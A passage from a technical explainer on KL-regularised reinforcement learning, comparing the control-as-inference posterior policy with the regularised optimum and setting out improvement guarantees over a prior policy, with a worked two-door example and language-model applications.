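The prior doesn't have to be fixed or simple. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) uses the action distribution of a planning algorithm as the prior for a learned robot-control policy. The method learns the regularised Q-function of the current policy rather than the optimal policy. Intermediate penalty weights did better than either extreme and succeeded in some environments where both extremes failed.

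### Soft Q-functions for language models

Many recent methods for training language models have no value function at all. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes how they compare the rewards of a group of answers instead. But a language model also has an advantage for this purpose, because adding a token to a text is deterministic. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use a formula that holds in that case:

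Q(s, a) = β · log E[ exp( R/β ) ],

where R is the return from that point on and the expectation is over the prior's own continuations after action a. It may seem odd that the prior's continuations are enough, given that the soft value counts improved later choices. The exponential weighting accounts for the improvement. Behind the left door, the prior earns 4 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, and the formula turns those two facts into 1.850.

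Zhou and colleagues train a small model to predict the distribution of the prior's returns, then use its predictions to tilt a larger model's token probabilities without changing that model's weights. Because β is used only in the tilting step, the same predictor works for many values of β. A 1-billion-parameter predictor raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 25.4% to 27.1% on the harder MATH problems.

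Rare successes make the soft value hard to estimate. If an agent tries the left door ten times under the prior, there is a 35% chance that it never sees the 4 and would therefore estimate the soft value as 0. The error bound that Zhou and colleagues prove includes a factor that reflects this, which is roughly one over the prior's probability of success when the reward is 0 or 1 and β is small.

Another approach stores the soft Q-function in the language model itself. Rearranging the formula for q* gives

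Q(s, a) = β · log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) + V(s).

A policy and an estimate of V therefore determine a Q-function. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the Q-values as proportional to the change in the model's logits (its scores for each token before normalisation). This holds up to a constant for each state, which doesn't affect the choice of token.

Brown and colleagues train this combination as a single Q-function, so each improvement in the Q-values automatically changes the policy. Training starts with the policy equal to the prior, so all tokens in a given state initially have the same Q-value. The reward arrives only at the end of an answer, and one-step updates would carry it back very slowly, so the training targets combine predictions over many steps. The method earned about as much reward as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient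 method, on summarisation and dialogue with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the method's answers at every penalty weight tested, but the margins are uncertain because each comparison used only 32 prompts.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) instead adds up the errors in the soft Bellman equation over a whole answer and squares the total. The soft values of the intermediate states cancel in the sum, leaving only the first state's soft value, the final reward and the log-ratios of the policy to the prior. Zhang fits the same relation, the posterior in logarithmic form, by least squares. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Li's method solved 84% of problems within 16 attempts, against 74% for a policy-gradient baseline. Li says the method turns a single final reward into supervision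 for every token. However, the same total error multiplies every token's gradient, so the loss doesn't directly show which step went wrong.

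## Does the equivalence hold when the environment is random?

The equivalence does not generally hold when the environment is random. Conditioning on O changes the probabilities of both actions and their outcomes, but a policy can reproduce only the change in the action probabilities. The posterior policy then differs from the regularised optimum q* and can have a lower expected reward than the prior.

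Both happen in the chance version of the two-door example. At β = 1 the trajectory posterior is the same as in the choice version, so the posterior policy goes left with probability 0.701. But the left door still leads to a reward of 4 only one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.4. The policy's expected return is therefore 0.701 × 0.4 + 0.299 × 1 = 0.580, compared with 0.7 for the prior. The regularised optimum uses the doors' average rewards, 0.4 and 1, so it goes left with probability e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^1) = 0.354 and has an expected return of 0.787.

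Computing the trajectory posterior more accurately would not help, because it depends only on the prior's trajectories and their returns. These are identical in the two versions, so the posterior gives the same door probabilities in both. But the best policy favours the left door in the choice version and the right door in the chance version.

### What conditioning does to the transitions

Bayes' rule revises the probability of a next state in the same way as the probability of an action:

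P(s′ | s, a, O) = p(s′ | s, a) · P(O | s′) / Σ p(s″ | s, a) · P(O | s″).

Here P(O | s′) is the probability of O, counting only the rewards from s′ onwards, if the agent follows the prior. Conditioning on O shifts probability towards next states with a higher P(O | s′). Behind the left door, the probability of the reward of 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.858. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, we kept about 58 runs through the left door, and 50 of them had ended with that reward.

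Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, warns against confusing how often states occur in the prior's successful runs with how often they occur under a policy that imitates the actions in those runs. Selecting successful runs favours both good actions and "lucky draws" from the environment, but the policy can imitate only the actions. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call the resulting error optimistic inference, because under the posterior, chance events turn out as the goal requires.

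Conditioning on O leaves a random transition unchanged if every possible next state gives O the same probability. Randomness that doesn't affect later rewards is therefore harmless. For example, the posterior policy would not change if the colour of the room behind the left door were random.

### The risk-seeking backup

The same error appears in the step-by-step calculation. The probability of O after taking action a is proportional to exp(r/β) times the average of P(O | s′) over the possible next states. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the posterior's version of the soft Q-function:

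Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · log E[ exp( V(s′)/β ) ].

The regularised optimum uses r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] instead. Both take the same soft maximum over the actions at a state. Exact conditioning also takes one over the next states, although the agent doesn't choose those.

Because the exponential function curves upwards, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of exp(V(s′)/β) is at least exp(E[V(s′)]/β). So for the same next-state values, the posterior's Q-value is never below r + E[V(s′)], and the two are equal only when all possible next states have the same value. The excess is roughly the variance of V(s′) divided by 2β when β is large, and exactly that when V(s′) is normally distributed. Exact conditioning therefore overvalues actions whose possible next states differ in value. It gives the left door a value of 1.850, while the true average is 0.4.

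Large possible losses have little effect on an action's value under exact conditioning. Suppose an action earns 2 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Its average reward is −8.2, but at β = 1 its value under exact conditioning is ln(0.9 × e² + 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰⁰), or 1.895. The possible loss lowers the value by only 0.105, and making the loss a thousand times larger would have almost no further effect. Given an even prior between this action and a safe reward of 1, the posterior policy would choose the risky action 71% of the time, while q* would choose it about once in 10,000 choices.

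Levine attributes the behaviour to a mistaken assumption about control. Exact conditioning treats the agent as if it could alter the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty that grows as the dynamics depart from the true ones. By the single-decision identity, β log E[exp(V/β)] is the maximum, over all possible transition probabilities, of the average V minus β times the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities. Behind the left door that maximum is 1.850, the same as in the choice version, where the agent really can change the odds of the ending.

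The size of the problem depends on β.

| β | Posterior policy: probability of left | Posterior policy: expected return | q*: probability of left | q*: expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.400 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.976 | 0.414 | 0.231 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.580 | 0.354 | 0.787 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.701 | 0.426 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.708 | 0.485 | 0.709 |

When β is large, the two policies are nearly the same because both stay close to the prior. As β falls, q* approaches the best policy, which always goes right, while the posterior policy approaches the worst. Lowering β to increase reward would therefore reduce the posterior policy's reward. The posterior policy earns more than the prior only when β is above about 1.97, where its value for the left door is below 1.

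### A theorem that equates the two policies

Theorem 2.2 of *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* equates the posterior policy with the regularised optimum and adds that this policy earns at least as much plain reward as the prior. The chance version is a counterexample to the theorem as a statement about MDPs in general. The posterior policy there is not q*, and it earns 0.580 against the prior's 0.7. (The guarantee does hold for q*, with or without random transitions, as the next section shows.)

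The theorem depends on an assumption in the paper's Definition 2.1, which uses one optimality variable per time step and writes the trajectory posterior as a product of revised action probabilities and unrevised transition probabilities. This requires the next state to be independent of all the optimality variables, given the current state and action. That is generally false for random transitions, because a next state with better prospects makes the later optimality variables more likely to be true. In the chance version, conditioning on O raises the probability of the 4 after going left from 0.1 to 0.858.

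If the assumption holds, the theorem's first claim is correct. Independence means that O has the same probability given any possible next state, so all these states have the same soft value, and the log of the average exponential equals the plain average. The paper still uses the log-of-average-exponential backup, which differs from the plain average only when the assumption fails.

The evidence gap compares whole trajectories, including their chance outcomes, so setting q to the posterior policy does not necessarily close it, contrary to the argument in the appendix. In the chance version at β = 1, log Z is 1.513 and the highest score of any policy is 0.744, so the gap is never below 0.768. The posterior policy's gap is 1.016, which is larger than the prior's 0.813.

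The mistake would also affect the paper's planning algorithm, which samples futures and weights them. The weights contain the average of exp(V(s′)), so with exact soft values and enough samples the algorithm would estimate the posterior policy and send the agent left 70% of the time. The difference doesn't arise when moves are deterministic and there is no discounting. Rubik's cube, one of the paper's test tasks, has deterministic moves.

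Discounting can bring the problem back even there. Like Levine, the paper treats discounting by γ as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step. This makes every task random, and exact conditioning then favours trajectories that happen to survive. The backup becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · log( γ · exp( V(s′)/β ) + 1 − γ ),

where ordinary discounting would give r(s, a) + γV(s′). Suppose the left door leads with certainty to a reward of 4, but only after 22 further steps with no choices to make, and γ = 0.9. The probability of surviving 22 steps is 0.098, almost the same as the chance of the 4 in the two-door example. The discounted value of the reward is 0.39. With β = 1, exact conditioning gives 1.84 and so prefers waiting for the 4 to taking an immediate reward of 1.

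### Fixing the dynamics

Levine's repair is to forbid the posterior from changing anything except the policy. He considers only trajectory distributions of the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) · q(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · q(a₂ | s₂) · …,

with the true starting-state and transition probabilities, and looks for the one closest to the trajectory posterior, as measured by KL(q ‖ posterior). Statisticians call this structured variational inference: an approximation that keeps part of the model's structure and optimises the rest.

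The transition probabilities now cancel in the divergence, as they did between a policy and the prior, leaving (β log Z − F(π))/β. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the regularised score F(π), and working backwards from the last step gives the backup with the plain average, r + E[V(s′)]. Fixing the starting-state distribution has the same effect as giving each prompt its own posterior. Treating a discount factor as random termination also becomes harmless, because the process continues with probability γ and termination has value zero, so the average next value is γE[V(s′)].

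The closest achievable distribution doesn't copy the posterior's action probabilities. Copying them makes the divergence at the doors zero, but each time the agent goes left, it faces the real odds of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of the posterior's 0.858 and 0.142, which adds 1.450 nats. The posterior policy goes left 70.1% of the time, so its total divergence is 1.016 nats. The regularised optimum has a divergence of 0.255 nats at the doors, but it goes left only 35.4% of the time, so its total is lower, at 0.768 nats.

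Some approximations relax the constraint, so the repair no longer works. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) compares planning methods for agents that are still learning how their environment works. It shows that a common approximation, which infers the states and the dynamics separately, tilts the inferred dynamics towards high-value next states unless the structure fixes the dynamics.

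After the repair, inference still produces the regularised optimum, but only as an approximation to the posterior. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids optimality variables by putting a posterior on whole policies, weighted according to their expected returns.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning under random dynamics is a distinct type of inference. They look for the policy that maximises

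(1/λ) · log E[ exp(λR) ],

an objective known as exponential utility. The parameter λ has the place of 1/β, but there is no penalty for leaving a prior, so it controls only the attitude to risk. As λ approaches zero, the objective becomes plain expected return. For any λ above zero it favours risk. At λ = 1 the doors are again worth 1.850 and 1, and the best policy under this objective always goes left. Finding the right type of inference therefore isn't enough to remove the risk-seeking, which comes from averaging exponentiated returns.

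Methods that look for the single most probable trajectory, or for the best fixed sequence of actions, can also fail in random environments. Both are exact for planning when the dynamics are deterministic, but a fixed sequence can't react to what happens along the way. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 small synthetic problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end. An approximate version of their planning inference chose better actions than exact versions of the alternatives when the dynamics were highly random, but worse ones when there was little randomness.

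### What exact conditioning guarantees

In a random environment, exact conditioning still improves the probability of the event it conditions on. Russo proves this for success conditioning, a widely used procedure in which a developer runs the prior, keeps the trajectories that succeeded, and trains a new policy to imitate their actions. One example is fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers.

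Let S(s, a) be the probability of eventual success if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the prior, and let S(s) be its average over the prior's actions. Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · S(s, a) / S(s).

Each action's probability changes in proportion to its success rate, which averages over good and bad luck. An action therefore gains probability only if it succeeds more often than the prior's average. This is why imitating partly lucky trajectories does not lower the success rate.

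Russo measures the change in the policy by the χ² divergence, Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a). He also defines the action-influence of a state, which describes how much the choice of action matters there:

I(s) = ( standard deviation of S(s, a) / S(s) )²,

with the standard deviation taken over the prior's actions. If all actions have the same success rate, the influence is zero.

Three quantities are exactly equal at every state: the relative gain in success rate from drawing one action from π₊ and then returning to the prior, the χ² divergence of π₊ from π₀, and the action-influence. This follows from the formula for π₊, which makes the relative change in an action's probability, π₊/π₀ − 1, equal to its relative advantage, (S(s, a) − S(s)) / S(s). The average of the square of this quantity over the prior is both the χ² divergence and the action-influence. The average of the relative advantage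 over π₊ is the gain, which works out to the same value.

Using π₊ for one step and the prior afterwards multiplies the success rate from state s by 1 + I(s). Using π₊ for a second step cannot lower the rate, because this factor is at least 1 at every state. Extending the argument to all steps gives the guarantee that π₊ succeeds from every state s at least 1 + I(s) times as often as the prior. The proof averages over the real transitions throughout, so it holds whether or not they are random.

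Success conditioning also solves an optimisation problem. Policy-improvement methods often maximise a first-order estimate of the gain, which assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. To keep the estimate accurate, they limit how much the policy can change, and this limit is called a trust region. Russo proves that π₊ maximises the estimate among all policies whose total χ² divergence is at most the total action-influence, with each state weighted by how often the prior's successful trajectories visit it. The data therefore determine the size of the trust region, whereas in KL-regularised optimisation the developer chooses β.

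The χ² limit restricts rare actions more than a KL limit does. Suppose an action has probability δ under the prior, and the divergence must stay below a fixed limit. Russo shows that the highest probability a policy can assign to the action shrinks like √δ under χ² and like 1/log(1/δ) under KL. When δ is one in a million, these are 0.001 and 0.072, ignoring constants that depend on the limit.

This caution can leave the policy almost unchanged. In Russo's example, two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the prior picks each half the time. The success-conditioned policy picks the better arm with probability 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always picking the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap. The action-influence is only 0.0001.

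Conditioning on O instead would not help, even at a very low temperature. With returns of 0 and 1, the posterior policy approaches the success-conditioned policy as β falls, so it never picks the better arm with probability above 0.505. The regularised optimum has no such cap and picks the better arm more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.001.

A developer can detect this failure without new runs by measuring the χ² divergence between the two policies along successful trajectories that the prior has already produced. This calculation uses only the policies' action probabilities and estimates the first-order gain, so a small divergence indicates that the policy has hardly improved.

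### When a likelier event means a lower return

Russo extends the result to returns between 0 and 1 by labelling each trajectory a success with probability equal to its return. The success rate is then the expected return, so conditioning on the label improves the expected return. If the probability of the label is instead exp((R − c)/β), where c is the largest possible return, the label is the optimality variable O. Conditioning on O therefore raises the probability of O, which is the same as raising the average of exp(R/β).

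In the chance version at β = 1, the posterior policy raises the average of exp(R) from 4.539 under the prior to 5.269, but lowers the expected return from 0.7 to 0.580. The 16.1% increase in the average of exp(R) equals both the action-influence at the doors and the χ² divergence. The regularised optimum instead lowers the average of exp(R) to 4.009 and raises the expected return to 0.787.

The conflict cannot arise if the return has only two possible values, such as pass and fail. The average of exp(R/β) and the expected return then both rise exactly when the probability of the higher value rises. The posterior policy's expected return is therefore at least as high as the prior's, even in a random environment, although the policy still generally differs from q*. In the chance version, gambling on the 4 is a mistake only because there is a third possible return, the safe 1.

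When returns take many values, developers often define success as a return above some threshold. Russo treats such a definition as a proxy for the real objective. At a state, the ratio of the proxy's gain in expected return to the faithful label's gain is the product of two factors. The first is the square root of the ratio of the proxy's action-influence to the faithful label's, which is larger if the proxy separates the actions more sharply. The second is the correlation, across the prior's actions, between how good each action is under the proxy and how good it really is.

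For the doors, dividing the returns by 4 gives the faithful label. Conditioning on four different events in the chance version gives the following results.

| Event | Its probability under the prior | Its probability under the new policy | Probability of going left | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label drawn with probability R/4 | 0.175 | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.829 |
| Return above 0 | 0.55 | 0.918 | 0.091 | 0.945 |
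| Return above 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| O at β = 1 | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.701 | 0.580 |

Every event becomes more likely, as the theorem requires. A threshold at 0 does better than the faithful label, because the right door always passes and the left door rarely does. A threshold at 1 produces the worst possible policy, because only the left door, which is the gamble, can pass.

Russo finds the same pattern with 100 arms. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, with most outcomes near 0 or 1, and the other averages 0.9, with outcomes close to that. Moderately high thresholds select the good arm and do much better than the faithful label, while very high thresholds favour the volatile arms and do worse than the prior. A typical volatile arm exceeds 0.8 about 30% of the time, compared with 92% for the good arm. But it exceeds 0.99 more often than the good arm does, 6.4% of the time compared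 with 1.5%.

Decision Transformers, sequence models that predict actions from a state and a desired return, have the same weakness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling task with one action that always earns 1 and two whose rewards are random. Methods that condition on a high return fail there even with unlimited data, because the high returns in the data came from luck. The paper shows that such methods can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on the environment's randomness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists nearly deterministic dynamics among the conditions under which they recover the best policy.

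Russo's formula also applies to O, which is a proxy for the return. At β = 1, O's action-influence is 0.161, close to the faithful label's 0.184, but its correlation with the real value of the doors is −1. Raising β brings exp(R/β) closer to a linear function of R, and the correlation becomes 1 once β exceeds about 1.97, but by then the influence is very small. In the chance version, the posterior policy gains at most about 0.014 over the prior, whatever the value of β, while conditioning on the faithful label gains 0.129.

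## When is the new policy guaranteed to earn more than the prior?

The regularised optimum q* never has a lower expected return than the prior, whether or not the environment is random. The proof takes one line:

**J(q\*) ≥ F(q\*) ≥ F(π₀) = J(π₀).**

The return of q* is at least its score, because the score is the return minus a penalty that is never negative. The score of q* is at least the prior's, because q* has the highest score of any policy. The prior's score equals its return, because its divergence from itself is zero. In the choice version at β = 1, q* has a return of 2.705 and a score of 1.513, while the prior's return and score are both 0.7. In the chance version, q* has a return of 0.787 and a score of 0.744, and the prior's are again both 0.7.

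The proof works for any positive β and any penalty that is never negative and is zero for the prior. It doesn't use exponentials or Bayes' rule. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) claim a similarly general guarantee for an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset, one that doesn't depend on the choice of distance.

An entropy bonus doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose the right door gives a reward of 1 and the left door leads to a choice among 100 endings with no reward. A prior that is uniform at both decisions earns 0.5. With an entropy bonus and β = 1, the 100 endings give the left door a soft value of ln 100, or 4.6, so the resulting policy goes left 97% of the time and earns 0.026. With the KL penalty, the left door has a soft value of zero, so q* goes right 73% of the time and earns 0.73.

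### Why the shape of the tilt is not enough

*Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* argues for the same inequality differently in its Lemma A.2. The new policy is the prior times the exponential of the soft Q-function. The paper argues that this formula moves probability towards actions with a larger expected return, so the new policy must be an improvement. That is correct for a single decision, where moving probability from lower rewards to higher ones raises the average.

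When the agent makes several decisions, the soft Q-function can favour an action that has a low return under the prior, such as the left door in the choice version. If the agent changed only its choice of door, its return would fall from 0.7 to 0.580. The return rises to 2.705 because the agent also changes its choice of ending. An argument about the shape of the tilt at each state doesn't establish that the changes at different states together raise the return.

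The same argument would apply to the posterior policy in the chance version, where the conclusion is false. That policy has the same form and the same door probabilities, but its return is 0.580. The one-line proof avoids this error because it applies only to the policy with the highest score, and the posterior policy's score in the chance version is 0.497, below the prior's.

### The guarantee at every state

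Write V^π(s) for the plain expected return from state s onwards under policy π, and V(s) for the soft value. Then, at every state the prior can reach,

V^{q*}(s) ≥ V(s) ≥ V^{π₀}(s).

The same proof works with s as the starting point, because the soft Bellman equations make q* optimal from every state. In the choice version, the three values behind the left door are 3.434, 1.850 and 0.4.

For a language model, each prompt is a starting state. The exact optimum therefore earns at least as much as the prior on every prompt, so a gain on easy prompts can't conceal a loss on hard ones. (A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so training can trade one prompt against another.)

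When transitions are deterministic, the new policy not only earns at least as much as the prior on average but is also at least as likely to reach any given return threshold. This is because tilting multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(R/β)/Z, which increases with the return R. In the choice version, the probability of earning at least 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.901, and the probability of earning 4 rises from 0.05 to 0.601.

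Random transitions remove this extra protection. Suppose the prior is equally likely to choose a guaranteed reward of 1 or a gamble that yields 4 or 0 with equal probability. At β = 1, q* takes the gamble 73% of the time. The expected return rises from 1.5 under the prior to 1.73, but the chance of earning nothing also rises, from 25% to 37%.

### How much more the new policy earns

The size of the gain follows from the earlier formula for the score of any policy, F(π) = V(s₁) − β · E_π[ Σ KL(π ‖ q*) ], where the sum runs over the states that π visits. For the prior, the score is the plain return, so

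J(π₀) = V(s₁) − β · E_{π₀}[ Σ KL(π₀ ‖ q*) ].

For q*, the score is V(s₁), so adding back its penalty gives its plain return:

J(q*) = V(s₁) + β · E_{q*}[ Σ KL(q* ‖ π₀) ].

Subtracting one from the other leaves

**J(q\*) − J(π₀) = β · ( E_{q\*}[ Σ KL(q\* ‖ π₀) ] + E_{π₀}[ Σ KL(π₀ ‖ q\*) ] ).**

In the choice version at β = 1, the two divergences are 1.192 and 0.813. They add up to 2.005, which equals the gain, 2.705 − 0.7. The formula also holds when transitions are random. In the chance version, the divergences are 0.043 and 0.044, and the gain is their sum, 0.087.

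The gain in plain return is the sum of the increase in score, which is never negative, and the penalty that q* incurs, which is β times the divergence along its trajectories. The gain is therefore at least as large as the penalty, so each nat of divergence brings at least β of extra reward on average.

The formula for F(π) is well established. Later papers cite *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) for the version with an entropy bonus. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves it for discounted problems whose state space may be infinite. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) states it for a general prior policy and random transitions, in an analysis of imitation learning. For a single decision, Zhang gives the part about the prior: the best achievable score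 equals the prior's average reward plus β · KL(π₀ ‖ q*).

With discounting, each step's divergence has a weight of γ raised to the number of earlier steps. The gain formula still holds with these weights, even though q* no longer matches the trajectory posterior.

Developers can also use the formula to check whether training has finished. They can estimate both divergences from sampled trajectories and compare the gain the formula predicts with the measured gain. For the policy that goes right nine times in ten, the divergences are 0.368 and 0.511, which sum to 0.879, but the gain in return is only 0.24. That policy therefore can't be the optimum at β = 1. A match would be weaker evidence, since a policy that isn't optimal can satisfy the equation by coincidence.

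The gain is zero only if q* and the prior agree at every state they visit, which requires all the prior's actions at each such state to have the same soft Q-value. Working backwards from the last step shows that their ordinary Q-values are then equal too, so the choice among them doesn't affect the expected return. In every other case the gain is positive, however large β is. Even when the gain is zero, a better policy may exist. If the prior always opened the right door in the choice version, q* would do the same at every β and never find the 4.

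Lowering β never lowers the return of q*. For any two values of β, each optimum scores at least as high as the other on the regularised objective at its own β. Adding these two inequalities shows that the optimum for the smaller β has at least as large a divergence from the prior. At the smaller β, it therefore incurs at least as large a penalty as the other optimum but still scores at least as high, so its return must be at least as high.

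### A test for policies that are not optimal

In practice, training rarely finds q* exactly. But the one-line proof also works for any new policy π with F(π) ≥ J(π₀):

J(π) ≥ F(π) ≥ J(π₀).

At β = 1 in the choice version, the policy that always chooses the 4 scores 1.004, which is above the prior's return of 0.7. It therefore passes the test even though it is not optimal. The best policy in a restricted set also passes if the set contains the prior.

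A policy can fail the test and still earn more than the prior. For example, the policy that goes right nine times in ten does so at β = 1.

Anyone who can measure the score can also measure the return directly, but the test is still useful because training algorithms try to raise the score. If training starts from the prior and no update lowers the score, the return never falls below the prior's, though it can fall from one update to the next. For example, an update from the policy that always goes for the 4 to the regularised optimum would raise the score from 1.004 to 1.513 but lower the return from 4 to 2.705.

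The guarantee compares the optimum only with the policy in the penalty, which may not be the policy from which training starts. Suppose a developer starts from the policy that goes right nine times in ten, keeps π₀ in the penalty, and sets β to 10. The optimum then earns 0.790, which is more than the prior's 0.7 but less than the starting policy's 0.94. The same can happen when a developer continues to train a fine-tuned language model while still penalising divergence from the original model.

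### Tilting by the prior's ordinary Q-values

The soft Q-function is hard to estimate because it depends on how well an improved policy would act later. The prior's ordinary Q-function, Q₀(s, a), is easier, because an agent can estimate it by following the prior and averaging the returns. Many algorithms therefore use the policy

π̂(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp( Q₀(s, a)/β ),

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Policy mirror descent repeats this update, with the latest policy as the prior each time. The natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters, takes the same step if the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) uses the update to learn continuous control tasks.

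With more than one decision, π̂ is usually not the regularised optimum, so its improvement over the prior needs a separate proof. At each state s, π̂ maximises the average of Q₀ minus β times the divergence from the prior. Following the prior at s gives V^{π₀}(s) with no penalty, so the average of Q₀ under π̂ is at least V^{π₀}(s). Taking one action from π̂ and then returning to the prior is therefore at least as good as following the prior throughout.

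To complete the argument, we extend this one step at a time until π̂ makes every decision, as in Russo's proof for success conditioning. The result is the policy improvement theorem, which is standard in reinforcement learning. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes out the argument for a method that trains robot-control policies.

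*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* proves a stronger inequality that includes the penalty. From every state, the regularised score of π̂ is at least the prior's unregularised return, so π̂ always satisfies F(π̂) ≥ J(π₀).

Applying the single-decision gain formula at each state, with Q₀ as the reward, gives the exact gain:

J(π̂) − J(π₀) = β · E_π̂[ Σ ( KL(π̂ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π̂) ) ].

Both divergences are averages over π̂'s trajectories, whereas the formula for q* averages one of them over the prior's. In the choice version at β = 1, π̂ goes left with probability 0.3543. The sum of the two divergences is 0.087 at the doors and 3.034 at the choice of ending. The gain is 0.087 + 0.3543 × 3.034 = 1.162, so π̂ earns 1.862, compared with 2.705 for q*.

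| β | Return of q* | Return of π̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.000 | 1.007 |
| 0.5 | 3.916 | 1.692 |
| 1 | 2.705 | 1.862 |
| 2 | 1.401 | 1.342 |
| 10 | 0.790 | 0.791 |

Every return in the table is above the prior's 0.7, but only q*'s return rises steadily as β falls. When β is low, π̂ almost always goes right, which would be the best choice if the agent still picked the ending as the prior does. π̂ has learned to pick the ending worth 4, but it rarely reaches that choice because it goes right.

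When β is above about 3.64, π̂ earns slightly more than q*. At these temperatures, the left door is still worth less than 1 even after the choice of ending improves, and π̂ goes left less often than q*. The policy q* is optimal in that it has the highest score, but it doesn't necessarily have the highest return. The two policies are also nearly identical at these temperatures. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that tilting by the ordinary Q-function gives approximately the regularised optimum when the policy stays close to the prior.

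Zhang explains the difference between the two for language models. Tilting each token's probability by its ordinary value requires a separate normalising constant at every position. The product of the tilted probabilities matches the posterior over complete answers only if the constants multiply to the same number for every possible answer to the prompt. The doors example doesn't meet this condition, because going left leads to a second decision with its own constant. π̂'s odds of going left are therefore lower than q*'s by a factor of e^1.45, or about 4.3.

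Zhang nevertheless uses the token-level version as the main method. The final reward of a sampled answer is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary Q-value, even when the model uses tools with random outputs, but it can't in general replace the soft value.

An algorithm can get from π̂ to q* by repeating the calculation with the original prior. It computes the regularised Q-function of π̂, which is the expected return minus the later penalties, then tilts π₀ by this function. In the choice version, the left door's value rises from 0.4 to 1.850, so the next policy is q*. In general, each round makes one more decision optimal, counting back from the last. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) proves that each round raises the score by β times the divergence of the old policy from the new one, along the new policy's trajectories. For the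 doors, increases of 0.558 and 0.255 take the score from 0.7 to 1.513.

The algorithm doesn't have to reach π̂ exactly either. Brown and colleagues prove that a partial step is enough if, at every state, the new policy diverges no more from the tilted policy than the old policy did. Their theorem guarantees a higher regularised score, not a higher plain return at every step. But if the old policy is the prior, its regularised score equals its plain return, so the new policy's higher score means it also earns more than the prior.

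The theorem requires the divergence to be KL(new ‖ tilted). *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) gives a counterexample in which minimising KL(tilted ‖ new) instead doesn't improve the policy. The paper also shows that reducing the divergence on average across states can be enough if the new policy also doesn't move too far from the old one.

### Bounds that limit the change in visited states

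Conservative policy iteration, from 2002, and trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, guarantee improvement by limiting how much the policy changes. They start from an exact formula for the gain of any new policy π over the old one:

J(π) − J(π₀) = E_π[ Σ ( Σₐ π(a | s) · Q₀(s, a) − V^{π₀}(s) ) ].

The term in the inner brackets is the advantage of following π for one step at state s, and the outer sum adds these advantages over the states π visits. Without running π, a developer can compute only the first-order estimate, which uses the states the old policy visits.

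This estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the right door in the choice version paid 0.3, so that the prior earned 0.35. A new policy always goes left, but picks the 4 with probability 0.08 instead of 0.1. Going left has an advantage of 0.05, and picking the 4 less often loses 0.08 each time the policy reaches the choice of ending. The estimate halves that loss because the prior reaches the choice only half the time, so the estimated gain is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. The new policy in fact reaches the choice every time and earns 0.32, which is 0.03 less than the prior.

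The bounds subtract an allowance for this error:

true gain ≥ estimated gain − C × (largest KL divergence at any state).

For episodes with T decisions, C = T(T − 1) · A is large enough, where A is the largest absolute advantage of any single action. If the two policies run side by side and take the same action whenever possible, the chance that they have already chosen different actions grows with the number of steps. A longer episode also has more steps at which such a difference matters, so C grows roughly with the square of T.

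For the doors, T is 2 and A is 3.6, so C is 7.2. At β = 1, the estimated gain of π̂ is 1.604, but its largest divergence from the prior is 1.450, which makes the allowance 10.4. The bound therefore permits a loss of up to 8.8, although the true gain is 1.162. At β = 10, the estimated gain is 0.093 and the allowance is 0.058, so the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.036. The true gain is 0.091.

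The proofs for q* and π̂ need no such allowance and place no limit on the size of the change. They account directly for the states the new policy visits, because q* is optimal over whole trajectories and π̂ has a non-negative advantage at every state. The weaker bounds, however, apply to any new policy, including one that lowers the advantage at some states, and require only data from the old policy.

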